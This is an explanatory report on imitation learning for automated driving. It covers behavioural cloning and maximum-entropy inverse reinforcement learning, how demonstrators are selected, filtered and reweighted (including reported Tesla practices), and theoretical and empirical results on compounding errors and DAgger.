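# Inferring a driver's intent from demonstrations: behavioural cloning, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and whose driving counts

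## Demonstrations, policies, rewards and intent

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a skill from records of someone who already has it. For an automated car, the records show the traffic around human drivers and how they used the wheel and pedals. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), engineers use this approach when they have skilled examples, when a score for good performance is hard to design, or when learning by trial and error would be unsafe. Driving meets all three conditions.

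The two main methods are behavioural cloning, which copies the driver's actions directly, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers preferences that would explain those actions. With IRL, a car can act on the inferred preferences in places the driver never went. Neither method determines whether the car should drive like the recorded driver.

### A driver behind a slow lorry

A driver doing 110 km/h on a motorway comes up behind a lorry doing 80. The next lane is free for the moment, but a faster car is approaching in it from behind. She can pull out ahead of that car, or brake, let it pass and then pull out.

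The situation, called the "state" in technical papers, is everything about that moment that bears on her choice, including the positions and speeds of the three vehicles, the lanes and the road ahead. An action is what she does next. It can be described by her use of the steering, accelerator or brake, or more coarsely as "change lane" or "stay". Her action and the other drivers' movements produce a new situation, in which she acts again. The whole sequence of situations and actions is a trajectory. A recording of her driving is a demonstration, and she is the demonstrator.

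A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. "Pull out if the car behind is more than 60 metres away, otherwise wait" is a crude policy. It doesn't include the driver's reasons, which are represented by features and a reward. Features are measured properties of driving, such as delay or distance to the next car. The reward is a number that scores situations or trajectories by how much the driver is assumed to want them.

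As an invented example, suppose only two features matter: seconds of delay, and the number of metres by which the tightest gap falls short of 50. Pulling out now causes no delay but leaves a gap of 15 metres, which is 35 short. Waiting takes 8 seconds and leaves 40 metres, which is 10 short. If each second has a weight of −1 and each missing metre a weight of −0.2, pulling out scores −7 and waiting scores −10, so a driver with these weights pulls out. If another driver's weight on missing metres is −0.5, the scores are −17.5 and −13, so that driver waits. Both drivers see the same road and care about the same features, but they choose differently because one weight differs.

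Habitual trade-offs like these make up a person's driving style, and researchers usually measure it on a scale from defensive (large margins) to aggressive (small margins). In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) built almost the same scene in a driving simulator, with a slow car ahead and another approaching fast in the lane the driver needs. Their features for this scene were the distance and time gap to the car in front, both while following and during the lane change.

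The standard mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define it by five ingredients: the possible situations, the possible actions, the probability of each next situation given the present one and the action, the reward R, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, which shrinks rewards that lie further off. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

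R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s and a stand for the situation and the action at each step. With steps of one second and γ at 0.9, a near miss ten seconds away counts about a third as much as one now. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward itself as a weighted sum, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … , in which each φ is a feature and each w its weight. The lorry example used the same sum with two terms.

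In a Markov model, what happens next may depend only on the present situation and action, so the description of the situation has to include everything relevant. Positions alone are not enough, because a snapshot of them does not show who is gaining on whom. Drivers' mental states are harder to include. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a richer framework with several drivers, each of whom sees only part of the scene and has an internal state (goals, traits, a mental picture of the surroundings) as well as a physical one. A recording captures only the physical states, so the methods have to infer the internal ones or do without them.

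### What cloning and IRL take in and give out

Behavioural cloning learns a policy from pairs, each containing a recorded situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. An engineer chooses a form for the policy, often a neural network, and a measure of the error between predicted and recorded actions. A computer then adjusts the policy until the error is small. This is supervised learning, which is also used to train programs to label photographs. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write down a reward or model how traffic responds. For the lorry scene, the cloned policy might give "pull out" a probability of 0.8, but it would have no separate quantity for delay or closeness that anyone could inspect or change.

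IRL starts from the same recordings, but in its classical form it also needs a list of features and a Markov decision process that is complete except for its reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains the demonstrated behaviour. A car can use this reward (in the example, the two weights) only after a further computation turns it into a policy. The answer is rarely unique. If the driver pulls out and her weight on delay is −1, then any weight on missing metres above −0.32 explains her choice, including positive weights, which would mean she enjoys tight gaps. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since it makes all driving equally good. Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this ambiguity by treating trajectories with higher reward as more probable, rather than certain, and fitting the weights to the whole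 record.

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between cloning and IRL with an expert who demonstrates fast routes across a city. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction and may fail at a junction the expert never visited. IRL might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference a car could apply anywhere. This is a textbook illustration, not an experiment. It also assumes that the fitted preference is the real one, but an expert who chose those roads because they were well lit would produce much the same demonstrations.

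### Two meanings of intent, two uses of a model

"Intent" has two meanings in this field, and researchers do not always say which they mean. It can mean where the driver is going or what she will do next, such as whether she is about to pull out. It can also mean what she prefers, such as how small a gap she will accept to save eight seconds. Brown and colleagues, who classify 200 published models of driver behaviour, distinguish the two. They use "intention estimation" for inferring what a driver will do in the immediate future, such as turning left or changing lane, and "trait estimation" for fitting the parameters that represent a driver's skill, preferences and style, along with conditions like fatigue.

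An intention of this sort may last a few seconds and a preference may last years, but they are easy to confuse because both have to be inferred from the same movements. A driver who stays behind the lorry for two kilometres may dislike tight gaps, or she may be leaving at the next exit. If the description of the situation omits the exit, IRL will infer that she is patient, even if she stayed behind the lorry only because she was about to leave.

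A model of a driver also has two uses, and Arora and Doshi group the applications of IRL by them: giving a machine the expert's preferences, and predicting what another agent will do. Both date from the start of the subject, when Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) proposed IRL both for acquiring skilled behaviour and for finding out what reward a natural system is pursuing.

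A model used to predict a driver's behaviour should reproduce it as faithfully as possible, including bad habits. An automated car joining the motorway must predict what the woman behind the lorry will actually do. If she tends to pull out without checking her mirror, a model that omits the habit is less accurate and more dangerous to rely on. In a model that controls the car, the same habit is a defect, so faithful imitation is a design choice that needs a reason. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, notes that some applications require perfect imitation while others need only similar behaviour or a similar result, and that the designer's objective and tolerance for deviation depend on the application.

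Hardly anyone wants a car to copy its user's driving exactly. Basu and colleagues describe the common view, which they go on to challenge, that the car should borrow its user's style "though not the imperfections". The qualification is sensible, but a recording doesn't show which parts of the driving are imperfections. An engineer needs some standard of good driving from outside the recording to decide that late braking is a lapse and a short following distance is a matter of taste.

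### The demonstrator assumption

The demonstrator assumption is that the learned car should drive as the demonstrator drives. Basu and colleagues name this assumption and test it in a user study. In their version, the demonstrator is also the user, and the assumption is that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars and defensive drivers want defensive ones. The assumption combines three claims that can fail separately, a division that is this report's own.

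IRL needs some version of the assumption that driving reveals what the driver prefers. Arora and Doshi describe the usual form, in which the demonstrator follows the best possible policy for her reward. Abbeel and Ng assume only that she is trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding". But suppose the driver behind the lorry pulled out because she misjudged the speed of the car behind her. The recorded 15-metre gap is then a mistake, and a method that assumes her choices reflect her preferences will infer that she likes small gaps.

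Another is that the person wants the same from an automated car. She may be content with 15 metres when she is driving and hate it as a passenger, when she does not know what the car will do next. In that case IRL could recover her preferences as a driver perfectly and still produce a car she would not want to ride in.

The remaining claim is that the car should serve the demonstrator's preferences. Abbeel and Ng's experiment includes a case in which only this claim fails. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and they judged qualitatively that their algorithm reproduced all five. In the "Nice" style the main aim was to avoid collisions, and in "Nasty" it was to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm gave a collision a weight of −0.0767 for the nice driver and +0.2340 for the nasty one. The nasty driving showed what the driver intended, and he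 wanted it copied faithfully, but the resulting car should not be allowed on a road.

More ordinary failures are more likely in practice. The driver closing from behind has to brake when the woman pulls out, and he never agreed to her trade-off. The passenger may also be someone other than the demonstrator. Gammelli and colleagues list "Who is the expert?" among their design questions, with answers that range from a human operator to a mixture of several experts, but they treat it as a question of how well the robot will perform, not whose interests it should serve. Better inference might identify the misjudged gap as a mistake, but it would not help the driver who has to brake or settle whose interests the robot should serve.

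One reason to learn driving from demonstrations is that a reward for good driving is hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng list some of what a motorway driver balances, including following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They write that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently state a reward for "driving well". People also teach teenagers to drive by showing them how, rather than by specifying a reward. In an example from Arora and Doshi, a designer might give a car merging onto a motorway +1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for the opposite. This reward omits the need to keep a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind, so she adds terms and tries again. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*,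 a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, describes such hand-tuning as tedious for the expert and usually poor in its results, and has the expert demonstrate his preferences instead.

This is a strong argument for collecting demonstrations, but a weaker one for keeping the demonstrator's exact trade-offs, because a person may be the best available source on how to merge and still leave too little room. IRL also still requires some specification. Abbeel and Ng had to choose the 15 features in their simulator, and the reward could not reflect the driver's preferences about anything else.

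Comfort is a second consideration. People differ in how much caution they like in traffic, so any single factory setting will annoy somebody. A style the passenger already knows is a reasonable first guess. Brown and colleagues mention a familiar-feeling ride as one reason a designer might want a human-like car. Basu and colleagues take the expression "back seat driving" as a sign that people want the driver to do what they would do. Both points are reasons to expect comfort, but neither measures it.

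Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, distinguish legal norms from the informal social norms that people use to negotiate the road. In congested traffic, the law forbids collisions but does not specify how a driver should cooperate or compete for a gap. They cite earlier research on human drivers indicating that following the informal norms makes a driver's behaviour easier for others to recognise and predict. An automated car that waits a full three seconds at every stop sign may leave the people around it wondering why it does not move, and one that hesitates between yielding and passing could cause a jam or a crash. The researchers do not recommend that cars break the law, and they say that cars should mimic human driving "or ideally improve upon" it.

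The argument is plausible, though Wang and colleagues reason from studies of human drivers and do not test whether people find an imitating car easier to predict. It also supports following the conventions most drivers on that road share, rather than the demonstrator assumption, because those conventions make a car predictable. A car that copied one person's habit of cutting into 15-metre gaps would be human-like but would still surprise the driver behind.

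## Choosing whose driving to record

Technical papers tend to call any demonstrator an expert. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "human expert demonstrations" for logged drives through ordinary city traffic. Basu's *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* points to the underlying assumption that the demonstrations represent the best possible driving. An engineer who picks a demonstrator is guessing about the person's skill, how closely they keep to the law, and how well their driving represents the people and roads the car is meant for. These criteria can conflict. A driving instructor is probably skilled and lawful but drives unlike most people, and the average commuter, who is more representative, speeds.

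### The available demonstrators

If a car is meant to suit its owner, she is the obvious person to record, because her driving is the best available sample of her own habits. However, nobody has checked her skill since her driving test, perhaps thirty years ago, and she may break the speed limit every morning. Her recordings also cover little of what a car must handle. For example, few owners have ever been recorded handling a burst tyre at 110 km/h.

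A company can instead hire drivers and tell them to keep to the speed limit, stop fully and leave a two-second gap. In small studies the researchers sometimes do the driving themselves, as in Abbeel and Ng's simulator. Instructions are a good way to get lawful driving, but IRL will attribute the employer's preference for a two-second gap to the driver.

Professional drivers have long experience, and their employers often already hold large driving records, such as the Pittsburgh taxi data used in early work on maximum-entropy IRL. But the job also affects how they drive. A bus driver pulls away gently because people are standing in the aisle, and a taxi driver may hurry to reach the next fare. Using these drivers as demonstrators for a family car assumes that such habits do no harm there.

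The cheapest method is to drive a car with sensors around and record every vehicle near it, so the demonstrators include novices, tired people and people who are late. This samples drivers in proportion to how far they drive there, so someone who covers 40,000 km a year on those roads is eight times as likely to appear as someone who covers 5,000. The recordings also include whatever lawbreaking is normal there. Wang and colleagues describe an experienced driver stuck behind a car that is waiting to turn left. He crosses a solid white line to pass it on the right, which breaks a rule but keeps traffic moving.

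A manufacturer whose customers' cars send back video can record on a similar scale and keep only the driving it likes. The drivers all bought that make of car, so they are an unusual group even before selection. How skilled and lawful the selected driving is depends mainly on the test the manufacturer uses to choose it.

A skilled demonstrator can still be the wrong choice, because a person and a car do not perceive the same things. Grislain and colleagues show this in a maze of 13 by 13 squares. Their demonstrator always knew where the goal was and went straight to it. The clone could see only a small patch around itself, and it never learned to search because no demonstration showed searching. When both had the same view, whether full or restricted, the clone soon reached the maximum score. In their road example, a driver in clear weather sees far ahead and drives smoothly, never needing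 to slow down, so a car that copies her speed in fog will probably fail.

### What a driving dataset records about its drivers

Grislain and colleagues ran their driving tests on a motion dataset from Waymo, the robotaxi company. They report that it covers more than 570 hours and 1,750 km of road in six US cities, in scenes of 9.1 seconds. The scenes include a map of the road, and the simulator that replays them represents each vehicle to the learner as a box with a position, a velocity and a heading.

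That list does not include drivers' age, occupation or years of experience. For most vehicles in a scene, these details would have been hard to obtain, because a sensor on a passing car can measure a van's speed but not how long its driver has held a licence. The company does know who drove the recording car and what instructions she had.

Without an identifier linking the scenes in which the same driver appears, an analyst cannot tell from the tracks whether a few people supplied much of the data, or whether a model fits older drivers worse than younger ones. A nine-second scene may show a car cutting into a 15-metre gap, but not whether its driver does this daily or did it once in an emergency.

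Waymo's scenes are also a selection. According to Grislain and colleagues, they come from a search for interactive behaviour, so merging and yielding presumably make up a larger share of the dataset than of ordinary driving. That is sensible if the aim is to teach a car to deal with other people, but it means that the raw frequency of yielding in the dataset is not an estimate of how often drivers yield in those six cities.

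### Filtering and reweighting

An engineer who dislikes part of the recorded driving can filter the recordings, discarding those that fail some test, or reweight them, keeping them all but counting some more than once. Engineers can also weight whole drivers, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with single manoeuvres.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 approaches to a stop sign, and the drivers stop fully in 50 of them and slow down but roll through in the other 950. A behavioural clone that imitates these drivers accurately will stop fully about 5% of the time and break the law the rest of the time.

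Filtering out the rolling stops would leave 50 recordings in which everyone stops. The clone would then stop nearly always, but the engineer would have thrown away 95% of the data, including whatever those drivers did properly, such as looking both ways or giving way to a cyclist. Suppose she keeps all 1,000 and wants the clone to stop 90% of the time. If each full stop counts w times, she needs

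0.05w / (0.05w + 0.95) = 0.9

which gives w = 171. The 50 full stops then count as 8,550, against 950 rolling ones. A target of 99% would need a weight of 1,881, and no finite weight reaches 100%.

Even the weight of 171 is right only if full and rolling stops happen in the same circumstances, which is unlikely, because drivers are more likely to stop fully when something is coming. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 approaches had crossing traffic, and drivers stopped fully on 40 of those but on only 10 of the other 900. With a weight of 171, a clone that can see the crossing traffic will stop fully 99% of the time when there is some and 66% of the time when there is none. Overall, it will stop fully on about 69% of approaches, well short of the target. This happens because giving full stops more weight also makes busy junctions seem more common than they are. To avoid this, the engineer has to set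 separate weights for busy and empty junctions.

The 1,000 recordings give no reason to prefer 90% to 5%. The engineer took the 90% figure from the law, her employer, or her own view of good driving, so the clone's behaviour at stop signs now reflects that source more than it reflects the drivers.

### How Tesla selected its drivers

Some of Tesla's choices are public, largely because its staff talked to Walter Isaacson for his biography *Elon Musk* (2023). The section *Cars that learn from humans* describes how Tesla's engineers used video from customers' cars to train a neural network to choose a car's path by imitating people. The network was for Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that had until then relied on hand-written rules. Isaacson asks whether such a system would be only as good as the average driver. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, answers no, "because we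 only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Workers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

On this account, Tesla chose moments rather than people, so a reckless driver's one good merge would pass Shroff's test. During a livestreamed drive in August 2023, Musk instead said that the key was quality data from good drivers, according to a paraphrase in *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X* (2023), published by the enthusiast site Tesla Oracle. Shroff's version is probably the better guide because it is more specific and comes from someone who worked on the system.

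The Uber standard is incomplete because the ratings come from the passenger, who notices hard braking and a late arrival, and not from the cyclist whom the driver squeezed against the kerb. Musk may have meant only "smooth and competent", and Isaacson does not indicate how the graders treated a smooth ride that broke a rule.

It is also unclear how much of the grading people did. Isaacson reports that the network had analysed 10 million frames by early 2023. He also reports that it worked poorly until it had trained on at least a million clips, and became really good after 1.5 million. At a minute per clip, grading 1.5 million clips would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for fourteen people. That is feasible, but according to Tesla Oracle, Musk said in August that a mixture of code and AI handled the curation. If so, software made some of the judgements about good driving, and an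 outsider would need to know how Tesla had set it up.

Later reports are less flattering, though they rely on unnamed workers who spoke to Business Insider. Quartz quotes Business Insider's report that some workers were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs so that they would not train the system to obey them. *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024) quotes a former worker who called this "a driver-first mentality". According to Electrek (2024), annotators also told Business Insider that they had worked specifically on routes used by Musk and by "VIP" drivers. If that is right, Tesla was reweighting its data by place as well as by quality, for a reason unrelated to good driving.

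The stop sign in the invented example closely resembles a real case at Tesla. During Elon Musk's livestreamed test drive of FSD V12, the car slowed at a stop sign and rolled over the painted line (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software, remarked that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk had first said barely 5%, and that Elluswamy, or someone who sounded like him, corrected Musk.

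If Elluswamy meant that 0.5% of approaches end in a full stop, each full stop would have to count 1,791 times for a clone to stop fully on 90% of approaches. But Notebookcheck reported that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs, which is a much stricter test. Drivers could fail it and still stop fully on, say, 30% of approaches, in which case each full stop would only have to count 21 times. Without the underlying count, nobody outside Tesla can tell which reading is correct.

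Kothari also reports Musk saying that Tesla "artificially trained" the system to obey the stop sign because regulators insisted. Tesla had already had to recall software over rolling stops. Neither Kothari nor Notebookcheck explains the artificial training, which might have involved extra clips of full stops, heavier weights or something else. It did not always work that day.

When the car tried to run a red light and Musk had to take over, he said, as Vice quotes him, that the solution was to "feed the network a bunch more video of traffic lights". This makes sense for red lights, because most people stop at them and the network had perhaps not seen enough of that kind of junction. It would not have helped with stop signs, because more ordinary video would contain the same small share of full stops. If only 0.5% of approaches end in a full stop, Tesla would have to search two million approaches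 to find 10,000 full stops, and somebody would still have to decide to look for them.

In *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application for European approval, Tesla says that the network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla lists a good understanding of traffic rules among the "natural emergent properties" of this learning, but by Musk's account, obeying stop signs had to be trained in. "High quality" does not simply mean lawful, because in the same document Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match the surrounding traffic.

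### What a record of demonstrators should contain

An outsider judging a car that learned from human drivers would first need to know how many people drove, how the developer found them, their ages and years of experience in broad bands, whether they drove for a living, and what share of the data came from the few drivers who contributed the most. The record should also state where and when they drove, what they had been told to do, and whether they knew they were being recorded.

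The developer needs to describe how it selected the recordings in as much detail as it describes the drivers. The description should include the graders' written instructions, with any signs they were told to ignore, how often two graders agreed on the same clip, and what the developer discarded. For behaviour that anyone can check, such as full stops, speeding and following distance, it would be most useful to give figures for both the raw recordings and the data after filtering and weighting. If full stops rose from 5% to 90%, for example, a regulator could see how far the developer had departed from its drivers' behaviour and ask why.

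Privacy is a reason to publish totals and keep the individual files closed. One Tesla employee described watching a stranger's daily drive as having "this very intimate view into someone's life", and a file with a person's age, job and route to work would be more intimate. For strangers recorded by a passing car, the developer would have to enter "unknown" for most personal details. It should do so rather than leave them blank, because a blank would not show whether the developer had no way of knowing or never asked.

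## Copying a driver's actions by behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats each moment in the recordings an engineer has chosen as a separate prediction problem. Most of its weaknesses arise because each driving action changes the next situation, and because the recordings leave out some of what the driver was responding to.

### The objective and the training steps

A policy contains adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. If the policy gives probabilities, training looks for the θ that maximises

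Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

where sᵢ is the situation at recorded moment i, aᵢ is the action the driver took, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ) is the probability the policy gave to that action.

Suppose the recordings contain ten nearly identical approaches to a slow lorry, and the driver pulled out in eight of them. A policy that gives pulling out a probability of 0.8 scores 8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2, or about −5.0. A probability of 0.5 scores −6.9, and 0.99 scores −9.3, because the logarithm heavily penalises near-certainty on the two occasions when the driver waited. A probability of 0.8 gives the best score, so the clone reproduces both her usual choice and how often she made it.

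If the policy gives a single number instead, such as a steering angle, training usually minimises the squared error, Σ (π(sᵢ; θ) − aᵢ)².

Training starts with arbitrary parameters. At each step, a computer draws a small random batch of recorded moments, runs the policy on them, measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the engineer periodically checks the policy on recordings not used in training. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, used batches of 120 moments. Every 20,000 steps, they checked the error on two hours of held-out driving, and they stopped training after the error had risen three times.

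A low error on held-out recordings means that the policy predicts the driver's actions well in situations she got into herself. Finding out whether the policy can drive requires a closed-loop test, in which its own actions affect the situations it faces next.

### Averaging over drivers who differ

Squared error fails when drivers deal with the same situation in different ways. Suppose there is an obstacle in the road, and half the recorded drivers pass 1 metre to the left of it and half pass 1 metre to the right. If the policy predicts a path x metres to the right, its average squared error is

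½(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)² = x² + 1

which is smallest at x = 0, so the clone steers straight into the obstacle. The error there is 1, compared with 2 for either of the paths that people actually took. Recording more drivers would not help if they split the same way.

Codevilla and colleagues used absolute error, which they say correlates better with driving performance. This only partly fixes the problem in this example, because every path between the two human ones has the same absolute error, including the one through the obstacle. If 60% of drivers went right, the right-hand path would have the lowest absolute error, while the path with the lowest squared error would be 20 centimetres to the right of the obstacle's centre.

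The usual remedy is to predict a distribution over actions. Grislain and colleagues divide the possible actions into 256 bins, and their network gives each bin a probability. With enough recordings of the obstacle, such a network would put about half the probability on the left, half on the right and almost none in the middle. The car could then draw an action at random using these probabilities, or take the most probable one.

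The distribution must allow two peaks. If the engineer allows only a single bell curve, the best fit is again centred on the obstacle. With the curve's width fixed, maximising the log-probability is equivalent to minimising squared error.

Even with a good distribution over actions, a clone may drive unlike any of the recorded drivers. If it draws a new action ten times a second, it could take a cautious driver's choice at one moment and a hurried driver's at the next. Near the obstacle this mostly corrects itself, because once the car has moved left, nearly all the drivers recorded in that position kept left. Choosing a following distance doesn't commit the car in this way, so a clone trained on a mix of drivers might repeatedly close up on the car in front and drop back.

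### How small errors compound

If a clone steers slightly too far left, its next view of the road is from a position the driver seldom recorded. It is more likely to make an error there, and that error moves the car to a position even less common in the recordings. Errors don't build up this way in a program that labels photographs, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next.

Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, recorded one person driving a Toyota Prius naturally along 29 km of highway-like road. They kept the stretches where the driver followed another vehicle in lane and trained a network to plan the same paths, using squared error as the loss. In a simulated copy of the car and the traffic, the clone drifted out of its lane after a few seconds.

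Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived an upper limit on how much worse a clone can perform than its demonstrator. Suppose a drive has T decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the clone chooses wrongly at an average rate e in the situations the demonstrator meets, its total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most eT².

For one minute of driving at ten decisions a second, T is 600. If e is 0.0001, or one wrong decision in 10,000, the limit is 0.0001 × 600² = 36. If each decision made while the car is out of its lane counts as 1, and all others as 0, this limit is an average of 3.6 seconds out of lane per minute.

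T appears squared because a longer drive has more chances to go wrong and more time afterwards for penalties to add up. Over 600 decisions, the expected number of mistakes in familiar situations is 0.06. In the worst case, all of that risk falls on the first decision. The clone then has a 6% chance of going wrong immediately, never recovering, and receiving a penalty of 1 at each of the 600 decisions, so the expected total penalty is 0.06 × 600 = 36. If the risk is spread evenly over the minute, a mistake comes halfway through on average, and the expected total is about 18.

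The limit is much lower if the clone's error rate is e in the situations its own driving leads to, which is what correcting it in those situations is meant to achieve. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this limit as ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. When u is 1, the limit in the example is 0.0001 × 600 = 0.06, or six thousandths of a second out of lane. If a swerve takes even a good driver three seconds to correct, u is 30 and the limit rises to 1.8. If the wrong action puts the car in a ditch, u is close to T and the advantage over the earlier limit disappears.

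These figures are bounds, so a clone that has learned to steer back to the centre may do far better than 36. The comparison between 36 and 0.06 also assumes the same e for both, although the situations a clone encounters are more varied than the demonstrator's and may be harder to learn.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that theorists had been too pessimistic about cloning. They study clones trained to maximise log-probability. The bound on such a clone's extra cost grows in proportion to T rather than T² if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and if the policy uses one rule throughout the drive and can represent hers exactly. Roughly, the chance that the clone departs from her anywhere in a drive depends on how many complete drives it has learned from, not on how long they are, and a departure adds at most T to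 the cost. Without further assumptions, correcting the clone in the situations it reaches itself cannot improve on this bound.

They tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The demonstrators were trained programs. A human driver fits the assumptions less well, because she may pull out one day and wait the next in the same traffic. Foster and colleagues show that for such variable demonstrators the squared growth is unavoidable in general, but can be avoided when mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. A car also cannot represent her rule exactly if the rule depends on things the car cannot sense. The researchers accept that cloning is probably unstable in practice, and argue that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

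### Correcting the clone in its own situations

The standard way to correct a clone is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced. It works as follows:

1. Record the demonstrator driving and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each of them.
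4. Add these situations and her answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best on a separate test.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can take control part of the time, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes the demonstrator's task as saying whether she agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done.

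Ross and colleagues tried the method on a racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person supplied the expert steering, and a simple linear controller learned to choose a steering value five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. DAgger added about 1,000 training examples per round, and the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

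They also cloned a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone had no example of what to do when Mario was pressed against one, and he often stayed stuck. More demonstrations from the program did not help, partly because it was too skilled to get stuck and so never showed how to get free.

DAgger is harder to use on a road because an unfinished policy has to drive the car while the demonstrator indicates how she would steer. Acerbo and colleagues ruled it out for their human driver. A common substitute is to create the missing situations artificially, for instance by altering a recorded image so that the car appears off-centre and pairing it with a steering command that would bring it back.

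They rejected this method too, because artificial corrections might distort the driving pattern they wanted to learn. The objection matters if the aim is to drive like the demonstrator, because the corrections make the car return to its lane as sharply as an engineer's formula dictates. Instead, they added a large penalty during training for planned paths that crossed the lane boundaries or reached the vehicle in front. The car then stayed in its lane in the simulated copy of the recorded drive, although it still broke a safety limit in some artificial tests. It also lost the quicker variations in the person's driving, and they attribute this to averaging squared errors.

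### From ALVINN to NVIDIA

Neural networks have steered cars since the late 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a system, usually dated to 1989, that steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University using a camera and a laser range finder. The network was tiny by modern standards. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), its inputs were a 30-by-32 camera image, an 8-by-32 laser image and one unit for road brightness, which fed 29 hidden units and 46 outputs.

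ALVINN was first trained on simulated images, so it was not yet copying a human driver. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that ALVINN could learn in under five minutes by watching a human driver, and had driven at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) reports that ALVINN drove up to 22 miles without intervention and at up to 55 mph, apparently in a later version with only four hidden units.

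The chip company NVIDIA returned to the idea with far more computing power. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network to turn images from one front-facing camera into steering commands, with the human steering angle as the only training signal. The training data had no labels for lane markings or roads. According to *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017), the network had nine layers, and its training data included simulated off-centre and wrongly angled positions of the kind Acerbo and colleagues later avoided.

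The 2019 survey of vehicle control reports that NVIDIA's system, which controlled only the steering, achieved 98% autonomy, and 100% on a ten-mile highway test. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the formula, which counts each human intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy. At 98%, a person still has to intervene about once every five minutes.

### A faultless demonstrator and a faulty clone

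Codevilla and colleagues tested cloning on a harder problem, town driving with other cars and pedestrians, in a simulator called CARLA. Their demonstrator was a program that had access to the exact position of everything in the simulation. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns, braked for pedestrians and never overtook. Because the demonstrator was a program, human bad habits and lapses of attention cannot explain the clone's failures.

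A trip counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time without a significant collision. In the town where it had trained, their best clone succeeded on 97% of trips when the streets were empty and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it succeeded on 90% and 24%. These results matched or beat those of the competing systems they tested on this benchmark.

In one study, more data often made the clone worse. Of the clones trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the one trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions. The researchers attribute this to dataset bias. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours add many more examples of those and few of the rare events that matter. The clone also reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training data.

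Some of the failures came from causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it. Suppose a recorded driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds, making ten decisions a second, and moves off at the last one. The rule "if stationary, stay stationary" predicts 299 of the 300 decisions correctly without using the light's colour, but a car that follows it never moves off after stopping.

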